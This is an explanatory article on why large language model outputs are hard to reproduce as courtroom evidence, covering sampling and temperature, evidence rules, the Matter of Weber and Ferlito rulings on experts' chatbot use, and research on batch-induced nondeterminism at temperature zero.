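# Reproducing AI Model Outputs in Court: Random Sampling, Changing Models and Contested Evidence

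## What it means to reproduce a model's output, and why the other side needs to

Reproducing the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means getting the same result again from the same input. In litigation, one side may rely on a model's output, such as an estimate of damages or a reading of a contract, and the other side will want to test it. A spreadsheet is easy to test because anyone who enters the same figures gets the same total. With most large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, the same question may get a different answer the second time, and a year later the model may no longer be available.

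American law has long-standing ways to contest expert evidence, but judges and rule-makers built them around human witnesses and laboratory methods. The main cases and rules were not written with AI in mind, as Baker and Hobart (2025) point out in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that US federal judges use. They add that the same AI tool may be more reliable at one time than at another, unlike the standard laboratory method of DNA testing.

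### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The program takes the text so far, beginning with the user's prompt, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, puts the vocabulary's usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then chooses one token at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

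The formula contains a setting called temperature, written T. If s_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a lawyer has asked a model about a signature, that the answer has got as far as "The signature appears", and that only two tokens are in play: "genuine", with a score of 2.0, and "forged", with 1.5. At temperature 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48, so "genuine" has a probability of about 62% and "forged" about 38%. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles both scores, the gap between them widens, and the split becomes 73% to 27%. At temperature 2 it narrows to 56% against 44%. The ranking never changes, only the odds. At zero the formula would require a division by zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token. Many services also cut off the unlikely tokens before the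 draw, and anyone who wants to repeat a run needs those settings too.

A single draw can strongly affect the rest of the answer. Once "forged" is in the text, the model uses it to compute every later score, and the sentences that follow will tend to give reasons for thinking the signature was forged. At temperature 1, the model draws "forged" in more than a third of runs, given the same question and the same picture of the signature.

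Small chances of picking a different token also add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, only about 5% of runs will pick it every time in an answer of 300 tokens (a little over 200 words), since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. An opponent trying to match one particular answer usually has an even lower chance. Two independent runs pick the same token about 98% of the time at each step, so they match from beginning to end roughly once in 400 attempts. Most of the differences will be harmless changes of wording, but some will matter, and nobody can tell from one printed answer which kind to expect.

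A computer can replay this randomness exactly, because the draws come from an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number, the seed. In the signature example, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "genuine" if it is below 0.62 and "forged" otherwise, so a draw of 0.70 always gives "forged". Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same seed must write the same text. If their texts are equal so far, both copies compute the same scores, and the same scores with the same draw give the same next token, so the texts stay equal. They supply a script that does this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, sampling 40 tokens at temperature 0.8.

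Lack of access to the model is a bigger obstacle for an opposing party than random sampling, because the proof requires both copies to use the same model files, software and starting text, and to produce identical arithmetic results. A party can meet these conditions by running a freely available model on its own computer, but generally not by using a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines. Some providers accept a seed but promise only a best effort to reproduce the output, and even at temperature zero, rounding errors on shared servers can change the text.

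### Repeatable, reproducible, robust, auditable

People who say that a result "reproduces" may mean any of several things. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so a computing paper from 2019 may use the two words the other way round.

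In a dispute between two parties, four properties need separate names. An output is repeatable if the same party gets the same result again with the same set-up. It is reproducible if the opposing party gets that result using what the first party disclosed. This is close to the ACM definition, in which an independent group obtains the result using the original authors' materials, but in court the original authors are adversaries and may not want to hand those materials over. A conclusion is robust if it survives reasonable changes of wording, settings or model. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, uses "robust" in much the same sense, for a result that stays similar when researchers analyse the same data in a different way. Auditability means that someone can check from records what the first party did, without running the model again.

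In a hypothetical case, a hotel sues a builder for overcharging. The hotel's expert gives 200 invoices to a language model, the model marks 41 as inflated, and the expert concludes that the builder overcharged on a large scale. Depending on what the expert did, the output may have any one of the four properties without the other three.

| Property | How the output has it | Why it lacks the other three |
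|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The expert runs the model on an office computer, and every run there marks the same 41 invoices. | The expert discloses only the list and kept no log of the original run. With "above market price" in place of "inflated", the model marks 6. |
| Reproducibility | The expert hands over the model files, prompt and seed, and the builder's expert gets the same 41. | The hotel's expert has since wiped the office computer. No log shows whether the 41 came from the first run or the tenth. The new wording still gives 6. |
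| Robustness | Five models and a dozen wordings each mark between 38 and 45 invoices, enough for the same conclusion. | The exact list changes with every run, whoever does it, and nobody saved the original prompt or answer. |
| Auditability | A complete log holds every prompt, setting, model version and answer. | The provider has withdrawn the model, so neither side can run it. The log also contains the wording that gave 6. |

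Repeatability is the least useful of these to the builder, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Reproducing the result confirms that the disclosed materials produce what the expert reported. It also gives the builder a working copy on which to try other wordings, which is how the builder would discover the 6. A log protects against an expert who ran the prompt ten times and reported only the run that suited the client.

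Published research often has one property without the others. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), for example, a study of a language-model pipeline that worked on records from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, came with files that let outsiders verify the counts and calculations. The raw prompts and responses were deliberately withheld, and the paper does not claim that anyone could replay the runs. An opponent given such a package in a lawsuit could check the arithmetic but would have no way to test the prompts.

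Reproducing an output also requires deciding how much of it has to be the same. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models did not reproduce their assessments even at the most deterministic settings they accepted, and that the evidence they quoted changed more often than the label they assigned. An engineer may be satisfied if the label stays the same while the quoted evidence changes, but a cross-examining lawyer would probably start with the evidence.

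### Four ways to lose an output

An output can slip out of the other side's reach for any of these reasons:

- The software chose its tokens at random, and nobody recorded the seed or the service never offered one.
- The provider changed or retired the model. As *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* warns, even the same model name may give different outputs later if the hosted system has changed behind it.
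- The second user words the question slightly differently, or puts the documents in another order, and the answer moves.
- Nobody kept the records.

The last of these covers more than the question that the user typed. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the visible request from everything the model receives, which may include hidden instructions from the provider, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and web search results. Reusing the same seed does not prevent web pages from changing. If an assistant searched the web in March and nobody saved the pages, a run in October starts from a different input, even if the user retypes the question exactly.

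Missing records also hide the other three causes. If the original settings and prompt are lost, a builder's expert who gets 6 invoices instead of 41 cannot say whether chance, a new model or a different phrase explains the gap, and the hotel's expert can blame whichever is most convenient. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on making AI output checkable, argues that re-running a model is not a dependable way to audit an earlier run, so an audit must rest on a record made at the time. That is right for establishing what happened on a given day, but the log of one run cannot show how often the method goes wrong. To learn that, someone has to test the model, or a close equivalent, on cases where the answer is known.

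### Discovery and cross-examination

Discovery is the pre-trial stage at which each side can require information from the other, so that both have time to test the evidence and prepare a reply. In federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to disclose, without waiting for a request, the documents and data that it may use to support its case. An expert's written report must contain a complete statement of the expert's opinions and "the facts or data considered by the witness in forming them". In federal criminal cases, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the government, on request, to let the defendant inspect documents and data that are material to the defence or that the government means to use at trial. This duty covers only what is in the government's possession, custody or control, which is a problem when a private company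 holds the model.

How much of an AI system counts as "data considered" is open to argument. Baker and Hobart give the example of a malpractice suit over an AI tool that reads medical images. The patient's side may want the developer's training and testing data, to see whether the tool was trained on data from people like this patient, and the other side may answer that no witness considered those data. Baker and Hobart expect judges to settle such questions case by case. They take a firmer line on trade secrets. They note that a court can limit who sees confidential material, and say that in most contexts a party that will not disclose material information about an output even under such an order should not get the output admitted.

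At trial, a lawyer can cross-examine the other side's witness in front of the judge or jury to find out how the witness knows something, what the witness left out, and whether a changed assumption would change the opinion. Williams (2026) observes in *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707* that a model cannot be cross-examined. The expert who used the model can defend the choice of tool and the wording of the prompt, but cannot explain from memory why the model produced one token rather than another. The closest substitute is to run the prompt again with something changed, so the opponent needs both the model and the original prompt.

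### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

A judge may have to decide whether a jury can hear expert evidence. The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a lie detector based on blood pressure. The court held that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, stresses in its 2016 report on forensic science that the *Frye* court looked for that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists, not among lie-detector examiners. This also matters for AI, because the people who sell or use a tool may accept it long before anyone else does. New York and some other states still follow *Frye*, but by 2016 more than half of the states had moved to rules like the federal ones.

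The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts in 1993 with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. *Daubert* made the trial judge a gatekeeper who examines the expert's method itself, and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended that duty from scientific experts to all experts. The Court in *Daubert* listed five factors: whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. None is decisive alone. The official notes printed with *Rule 702* in the U.S. Code (2023) explain the testing factor as whether others can challenge the expert's theory "in some objective sense", as opposed to a subjective approach that nobody can reasonably assess, and they warn judges against "taking the expert's word for it".

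Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the governing text. Since 1 December 2023 it has allowed a qualified expert to testify only if the party offering the testimony shows the court that it is "more likely than not" that four things are true:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
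- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The standard of proof applied before 2023, but many courts had been ignoring it. They left the jury to weigh a thin factual basis or a misapplied method, although the rule made either one a reason to exclude the evidence. Capra (2024), who was reporter to the committee that drafted the change, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* how the committee came to put the burden into the rule's text. The party offering the evidence must show only that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. Once the judge is satisfied, any further challenge can affect only how much weight the jury gives the opinion. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a judge need not make a finding of reliability if nobody objects. An opponent therefore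 needs enough material before the hearing to know what to object to.

Rule 702 applies to expert testimony. Williams explains that when a party offers machine output without an expert, courts may turn instead to Rule 901, which requires the party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. This is different from showing that a method works.

None of these provisions requires a model, or any other method, to give identical output twice. The federal rules committee once considered a rule, drafted by Capra, that would have required forensic experts' methods to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate for its intended use". The draft was numbered 707, like the later, unrelated draft on machine-generated evidence. The committee rejected it for reasons that had little to do with that wording. Members thought it overlapped with Rule 702, could not settle what "forensic" covered, and disliked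 singling out one group of experts. The rejection therefore does not mean that the committee found reproducibility unimportant, and scientists still treat it as basic. Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* quotes the PCAST position that studies must show a forensic method to be repeatable and reproducible and must give valid estimates of its accuracy.

The legal demand for reproduction arises indirectly, from the requirement that expert evidence be testable and from the opponent's right to contest it. A party whose model's answers vary somewhat from run to run can still try to satisfy Rule 702 by showing how much they vary and how often they are wrong. If the opponent has neither the prompt nor a way to run the model, it cannot check either figure, and the judge has to take the expert's word for them.

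## Matter of Weber: one investment question, four answers from Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a trust dispute had checked a damages figure with the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot. Judge Schopf, of the court for wills and estates in Saratoga County, New York, tested Copilot himself rather than take the expert's word. He asked it the same question on three court computers and got three different answers.

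### The property on Cat Island

Michael Weber died in 2003, leaving a trust for his son Owen with his sister Susan as trustee. A property on Cat Island in the Bahamas made up about 16% of what the trust received. Susan Weber kept it, partly for sentimental reasons, and combined trust business there with holidays. She sold it in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen Weber argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. To prove his loss, he hired Charles Ranson, a consultant on trustees' duties who charged $770 an hour.

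Ranson wrote a one-page supplemental report on damages in May 2024, midway through the hearing. He assumed a sale in 2004 that left $250,000 after closing costs, and used the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mutual fund, to estimate what that money would have earned. He testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Copilot, but he could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot used, or explain how it arrives at an answer. Nobody testified on whether Copilot's calculations allowed for fund fees or tax.

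### Three court computers

Schopf asked Copilot to calculate the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from 31 December 2004 through 31 January 2021. The last column below shows the constant annual return that would produce each figure.

| Computer | Copilot's figure | Above the lowest figure by | Implied yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 | $861 (0.09%) | 8.65% |
| Second | $948,209.63 | – | 8.64% |
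| Third | a little more than $951,000 | about $2,800 (0.3%) | 8.66% |

The fourth answer, which Copilot gave Ranson, is lost. The opinion prints neither that answer nor Ranson's own total. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (McGraw, Ayoub and Afzali, 2024), written by the trustee's lawyers, reports that all three court figures differed from Ranson's. This difference proves little, because the judge did not have Ranson's prompt and wrote a new question. Ranson may have asked Copilot about a different period or made a different assumption about fees. Some accounts wrongly say that the judge reran Ranson's queries.

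The differences among the three court figures are more informative, because the wording was the same each time. Schopf accepted that they "are not large", but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question. The test shows that Copilot's answer was not repeatable to the dollar. With fixed inputs, the question has only one right answer, so at least two of the three figures were wrong or rested on different inputs from the third.

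The test cannot show why the figures differed. Random sampling, different retrieved data or different software versions on the three machines could explain it. Three runs are also too few to show how far apart the answers might get. Above all, the 0.3% measures only how closely the answers agree with one another, so they could all be far from the truth.

### The same sum in a spreadsheet

The value of a fund investment with dividends reinvested is an ordinary compound-return problem:

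V = P × (1 + r_1) × (1 + r_2) × … × (1 + r_n)

Here P is the starting sum and each r is the fund's return for one period. For Schopf's question, P is $250,000, and the returns are sixteen yearly figures for 2005 to 2020 and one monthly figure for January 2021. Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that the fund's compound return is not hard to find, and that a calculator or an Excel sheet can do the rest.

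Suppose the fund had earned a steady 8% a year, a round number chosen for illustration and not taken from the fund's record. Over sixteen years and one month, $250,000 would grow to 250,000 × 1.08^(16 + 1/12), or $861,996. Anyone who enters that formula in a spreadsheet gets the same number.

With a spreadsheet, an opponent can also see which inputs to challenge. Leaving out January 2021 lowers the result to $856,486. Deducting an annual fee of 0.1 percentage points, so that the fund earns 7.9%, lowers it to about $849,200. Either choice changes the total by more than the difference between Copilot's highest and lowest answers. Working drafts that the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) considered mentioned averaging in a spreadsheet as an example of output too routine to need a reliability hearing.

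The same arithmetic shows that agreement among answers is weak evidence that they are correct. Suppose Copilot assumed that the fund returned about 8.65% a year when the true rate was 7.65%. The correct value would be about $818,000, and all three answers would be roughly $130,000 too high, even though they agree to within 0.3%. The opinion does not give the correct figure, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the three was right.

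The test dates from 2024. Current assistants can write and run a short program for this kind of calculation. If the expert keeps the program and its inputs, others can check the calculation as easily as they could check a spreadsheet.

### What the ruling rested on

Owen Weber would have lost even if no one had mentioned Copilot. Schopf had already found that Weber had not proved a breach of duty, so there was no need to determine damages. He had also found Ranson's calculations unreliable for reasons unrelated to AI, and these were far more serious than a 0.3% variation in a cross-check. Ranson began his calculation at the end of 2004, more than three years before the trust took over the property. His supplemental report left out the $485,000 from the actual sale. He testified that the industry standard was a fuller analysis of the trust's investment statements, and that he had not done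 one because it cost too much.

Schopf had admitted both reports over objection, but he gave them no credit in his decision. He then turned to AI as an emerging issue that deserved separate discussion.

That discussion involves three complaints that are easy to confuse: Copilot's answers varied, nobody could explain how it had reached them, and Ranson's figure might have been wrong. The lack of explanation mattered most. Schopf found no evidence in the record that Copilot was reliable, either in general or in the way Ranson had used it. He contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court accepted DNA software after a full *Frye* hearing on its formulas, its processes and the published research. That software also relies on random draws, so variation alone cannot be disqualifying. The varying answers only illustrated the concern about reliability, and nobody established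 whether Ranson's figure was wrong.

A model that gave the same wrong number every time would probably have done better in the judge's experiment, because three identical answers would have looked like confirmation. They would not have made up for Ranson's lack of a prompt, sources or evidence that the tool works, but they might well have reassured another judge. Rerunning a prompt to test accuracy counts against a model whose varying answers are off by a fraction of a percent, but not against one that makes the same $130,000 error on every run. Checking the answer against a hand calculation would reveal both errors.

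Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. Copilot recommended checking with experts, which he took as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. Goldman calls this "a bit of a parlor trick", since Copilot does not reason its way to such replies. They are generated text like any other output and contain no measured error rate. McGraw and colleagues got a more useful result when they gave Copilot the decision and asked it to summarise the court's findings on the expert's use of Copilot. Copilot warned that it had trouble reading the document, then answered that the court had found the use appropriate and the method reliable.

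### Disclosure and a Frye hearing

Schopf held that a lawyer has an "affirmative duty to disclose the use of artificial intelligence" before introducing evidence generated by an AI system. The evidence should then go through a *Frye* hearing on general acceptance. The court decides the hearing's scope and may hold it before trial or when the party offers the evidence. Ranson had insisted that using Copilot for expert reports was generally accepted in fiduciary work, but could not name a publication that supported him.

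This rule might not have covered Ranson's report. Schopf distinguished material that AI generates from material that people prepare with its assistance, and the duty as he worded it applies to evidence "generated by" AI. Ranson said he made the calculations himself and used Copilot to check them. Read literally, the rule might not require a future expert in his position to disclose that use.

Goldman objects to the rule as "AI exceptionalism" because experts already have to explain their methods. He argues that an expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over, and that one who asks a chatbot instead should hand over the queries for the same reason. He thinks a general reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. AICPA & CIMA, the accountants' professional body, gives similar advice in *Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge*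 (2025). It says an expert who relies substantially on an AI query should record the platform, prompt and date in the report, as with any other source. It also advises experts not to rely on such results in the first place, and suggests that an expert who used AI only to find a source may need to cite only that source.

Goldman is right that the ordinary duty covers this case. Ranson failed it by not keeping the prompt, and a spreadsheet can settle the compound interest in minutes, without an expensive *Frye* hearing on whether Copilot can calculate it. But his comparison leaves out a practical difference. A disclosed spreadsheet gives the other side the calculation, while a disclosed prompt gives it only the question, and the judge found that the same question may produce a different number. To show the work, an expert who used a chatbot also has to disclose the answer received and the number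 of attempts, and should preferably provide a separate calculation that does not depend on the model.

### Ferlito v. Harbor Freight

Six months later a federal judge on Long Island reached a milder result. Joseph Ferlito was hanging up a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, when the head came off and injured his nose and left eye. His expert, Mark Lehnert, had no engineering degree but had spent decades designing and manufacturing power tools. Lehnert believed that glue alone held the head too weakly and that a metal pin through the head and handle would have been safer. After writing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and he told the court he was "quite amazed" that the answer matched his opinion.

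The retailer asked the court to exclude Lehnert, partly because of the ChatGPT query. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.*, Judge Brown (2025) refused, applying Rule 702 and *Daubert*, not *Frye*. He found little risk that ChatGPT had impaired Lehnert's judgment, because Lehnert had consulted it only after forming his opinion and said he had not relied on it. Brown contrasted this with *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case from January 2025 in which the judge excluded an expert declaration that cited non-existent articles generated by ChatGPT.

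Ranson and Lehnert both used a chatbot to confirm work that they said they had already done. The Drug & Device Law Blog, which lawyers write for product-liability defendants, reconciles the two rulings by saying that Copilot generated Ranson's opinions while Lehnert formed his own, but the *Weber* opinion describes only a cross-check. The experts differed in how much support they had without the chatbot. Lehnert had pointed to other mauls on the market with the pin he recommended, and the retailer's lawyers could examine those without using ChatGPT. Ranson's own calculations were full of errors, and his check on them could not be repeated.

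### After Weber

*Weber* does not bind other courts because a county Surrogate's Court decided it. *Ferlito* does not cite *Weber*, and the Drug & Device Law Blog's survey of rulings on experts' use of AI lists no court that has followed or rejected it. The law firm Rivkin Radler notes in *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* that the decision on its face covers only Surrogate's Court practice, but the firm advises litigators in all New York courts to take note.

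New York's court system has since taken up the same questions. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), from the system's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, includes the views of its evidence subcommittee, which would go further than Schopf. The subcommittee would require lawyers to disclose any AI tools their experts used in forming an opinion, which would plainly cover a cross-check like Ranson's. It also wants *Frye* disputes raised at least 30 days before trial. The report records doubts about whether general acceptance is a useful test for technology that changes so fast. The committee may consider recommending a modified *Frye* test, but not a switch to *Daubert*.

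None of this is a rule yet. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June 2026, states that lawyers should not have to disclose their use of AI in preparing briefs and other court papers. It expressly excludes evidence, which it says is subject to "separate considerations and requirements". So for evidence, an opponent in New York still depends on the ordinary duties of disclosure and on whether the judge chooses to follow *Weber*.

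## Why the same prompt can give different text at temperature zero

An expert who wants to avoid the trouble in *Weber* may set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draws. On most servers, the same prompt can still give different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much the text can vary, traced the variation to how servers process many users' requests together, and showed how to remove it.

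### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The company gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba. It set the temperature to zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two continuations don't contradict each other. But those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

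Suppose one of these answers is an exhibit and the other side runs the prompt once to check it. The chance of getting the same text back is about 8% if the exhibit is the most common version, and lower if it is any other version.

When the company repeated the test with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Why the order of addition matters

A large model carries out billions of multiplications and additions to produce one token. The computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes. To save memory and time, language models commonly use a format called BF16, which has 16 binary digits (bits) per number. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078125, so the computer must round any value in between to one of those two.

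Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027, whose exact total is 1.0043. If the computer starts with the 1, both small numbers disappear:

1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1

1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1

If it adds the small numbers first, their total is just large enough to round up:

0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043

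1 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125

Both results follow the rounding rules. Formats with more digits reduce the discrepancy but do not eliminate it. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders using Python's standard high-precision numbers, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

### How other users' requests change the sum

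Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab found that the routines a model normally uses to produce text do not add up the cores' results in order of arrival. The unpredictable order in which cores finish therefore does not explain why the text varies, although it is often given as the reason. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU also gave exactly the same result each time.

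The order changes because of batching. A busy server collects requests from many users and puts them through the model together, which uses the chip more efficiently. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add the subtotals. In the example above, a single core that starts with the 1 gets 1, but if one core holds the 1 while another adds the two small numbers, the total is 1.0078125.

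A user's text can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Only the size of the batch affects the answer, not the content of the other requests. The server would give the same answers again if it received the same set of requests, but no user can see or control the whole set. The conditions are even harder to recreate afterwards because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a server may regroup requests while it is still writing the answers, so a log would have to record the batch for every token.

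Engineers call a routine batch-invariant if batch size does not affect the result for any one request. The software that produced 1,000 identical answers about Feynman used batch-invariant versions of the three types of routine that add up long lists of numbers.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding errors have no visible effect. At temperature zero, a small error matters only when the top two scores are almost level. Yuan and colleagues show the leading candidates at the point where two answers to the same question parted:

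| Candidate token | Probability in first run | Probability in second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", which won by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The size of the underlying shift follows from the formula for turning scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores:

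p_know / p_have = exp(s_know − s_have)

In the first run the ratio was 1.133, a gap of about 0.125. In the second run the gap was almost zero. In the earlier disputed-signature example, "genuine" led "forged" by 0.5, so a shift of this size would not have changed the word chosen at temperature zero.

Once one token differs, the text after it usually differs too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran the same requests on a server that batched them, with 512 tokens per answer. In most of the pairs they plotted, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost at once. This can happen without any further rounding error, because the model is now continuing two different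 texts.

### The same model on different machines

An opposing expert who downloads a model will often run it on different hardware from the first expert's. Yuan and colleagues tested what difference this makes in a study later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems, each in 12 set-ups. The set-ups varied the type of Nvidia GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the number of requests in a batch (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The other two, from Alibaba and Meta, answer more directly.

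The reasoning models varied most. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For the two models that answer directly, the figures on the same problems were below 2 points and at most about 210 tokens.

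The 9 points amount to fewer than three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above about 1.6 points. But an opposing party is more likely to care about individual answers than about average accuracy, and individual answers changed far more often. For one reasoning model, more than 90% of the answers on the larger set varied across the 12 set-ups.

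Greater precision almost removed the differences. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, only 2.2% of the same answers differed. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits of each number than BF16, which makes its rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller, so they change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks far less often. It also needs roughly twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed, and it used 34% less memory than full FP32.

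All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the study did not cover models above 70 billion. The results from the 235-billion-parameter model in the Feynman test show that large models can also give different text for the same prompt at temperature zero.

### Which words are at risk

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities instead of the generated text. They put ten general-knowledge questions to four models on four types of chip, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei, and varied the batch size. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens across runs. They stopped comparing at the first token that differed, so that the probabilities they compared always followed identical text.

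About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, while roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. Nearly all the movement was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding shifted the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities damps the shift near 0 and 1. If one token's score rises by a small amount δ and the others stay put, its probability p changes by about

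Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to about 52.5%, whereas one of 99% rises only to about 99.1%.

The pattern was much the same for every model and chip tested, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so switching to another model of this kind does not by itself solve the problem. The risk depends mainly on how many times the model's top choices for the next word are nearly tied. Long answers contain more of these near-ties, so an expert who asks for a five-page analysis is more likely to get different text on a second run than one who asks for a single word.

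It is less clear whether a busy or a quiet server gives more consistent output. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Fu's group used one chip and Yuan's used two or four, which may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested that. A quiet server is therefore not a good basis for an expert to call a run reliable.

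Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how likely an answer is to change between runs. If the expert kept those probabilities, an opposing party can check, without running the model, whether it chose "forged" with a probability of 99% or 50.1%. A high probability means that the word is likely to come up again, but it doesn't show that the word is true.

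### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they do without some techniques that keep every core busy. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software.

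Others have since reduced the slowdown. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode.

Deterministic mode also slows every request on the server, including those that do not need it. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole server had to switch modes, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

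Their alternative, LLM-42, does the extra work only for requests that ask for it:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way.
2. It puts those tokens back through the same model in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and notes which token the model picks at each position.
3. If the picks match, the server releases the tokens to the user.
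4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checked pick at that position, throws away the rest and continues from there.

Checking tokens is much faster than generating them because they already exist and the model can process them all at once. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Even when every request asked for deterministic output, the server had to redo at most 11% of the tokens. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary rate. Gond and colleagues tested it on only one small model, but the design suggests that a provider could offer deterministic output for a few requests, such as those meant for evidence, without slowing the others much.

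The expert has to choose the deterministic mode before the original run. Switching it on later makes later runs match one another, but they may not match an exhibit that came from an ordinary server. For example, someone holding a rare version of the Feynman answer could run the deterministic software a thousand times without reproducing it.

### What a seed fixes

At temperature zero a seed has nothing to act on, so it cannot prevent any of the changes described above.

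At temperatures above zero, the seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities the software compares them with. In the signature example, the boundary between "genuine" and "forged" was 0.62, so a draw of 0.621 gives "forged". If rounding moves the boundary to 0.622, the same draw from the same seed gives "genuine".

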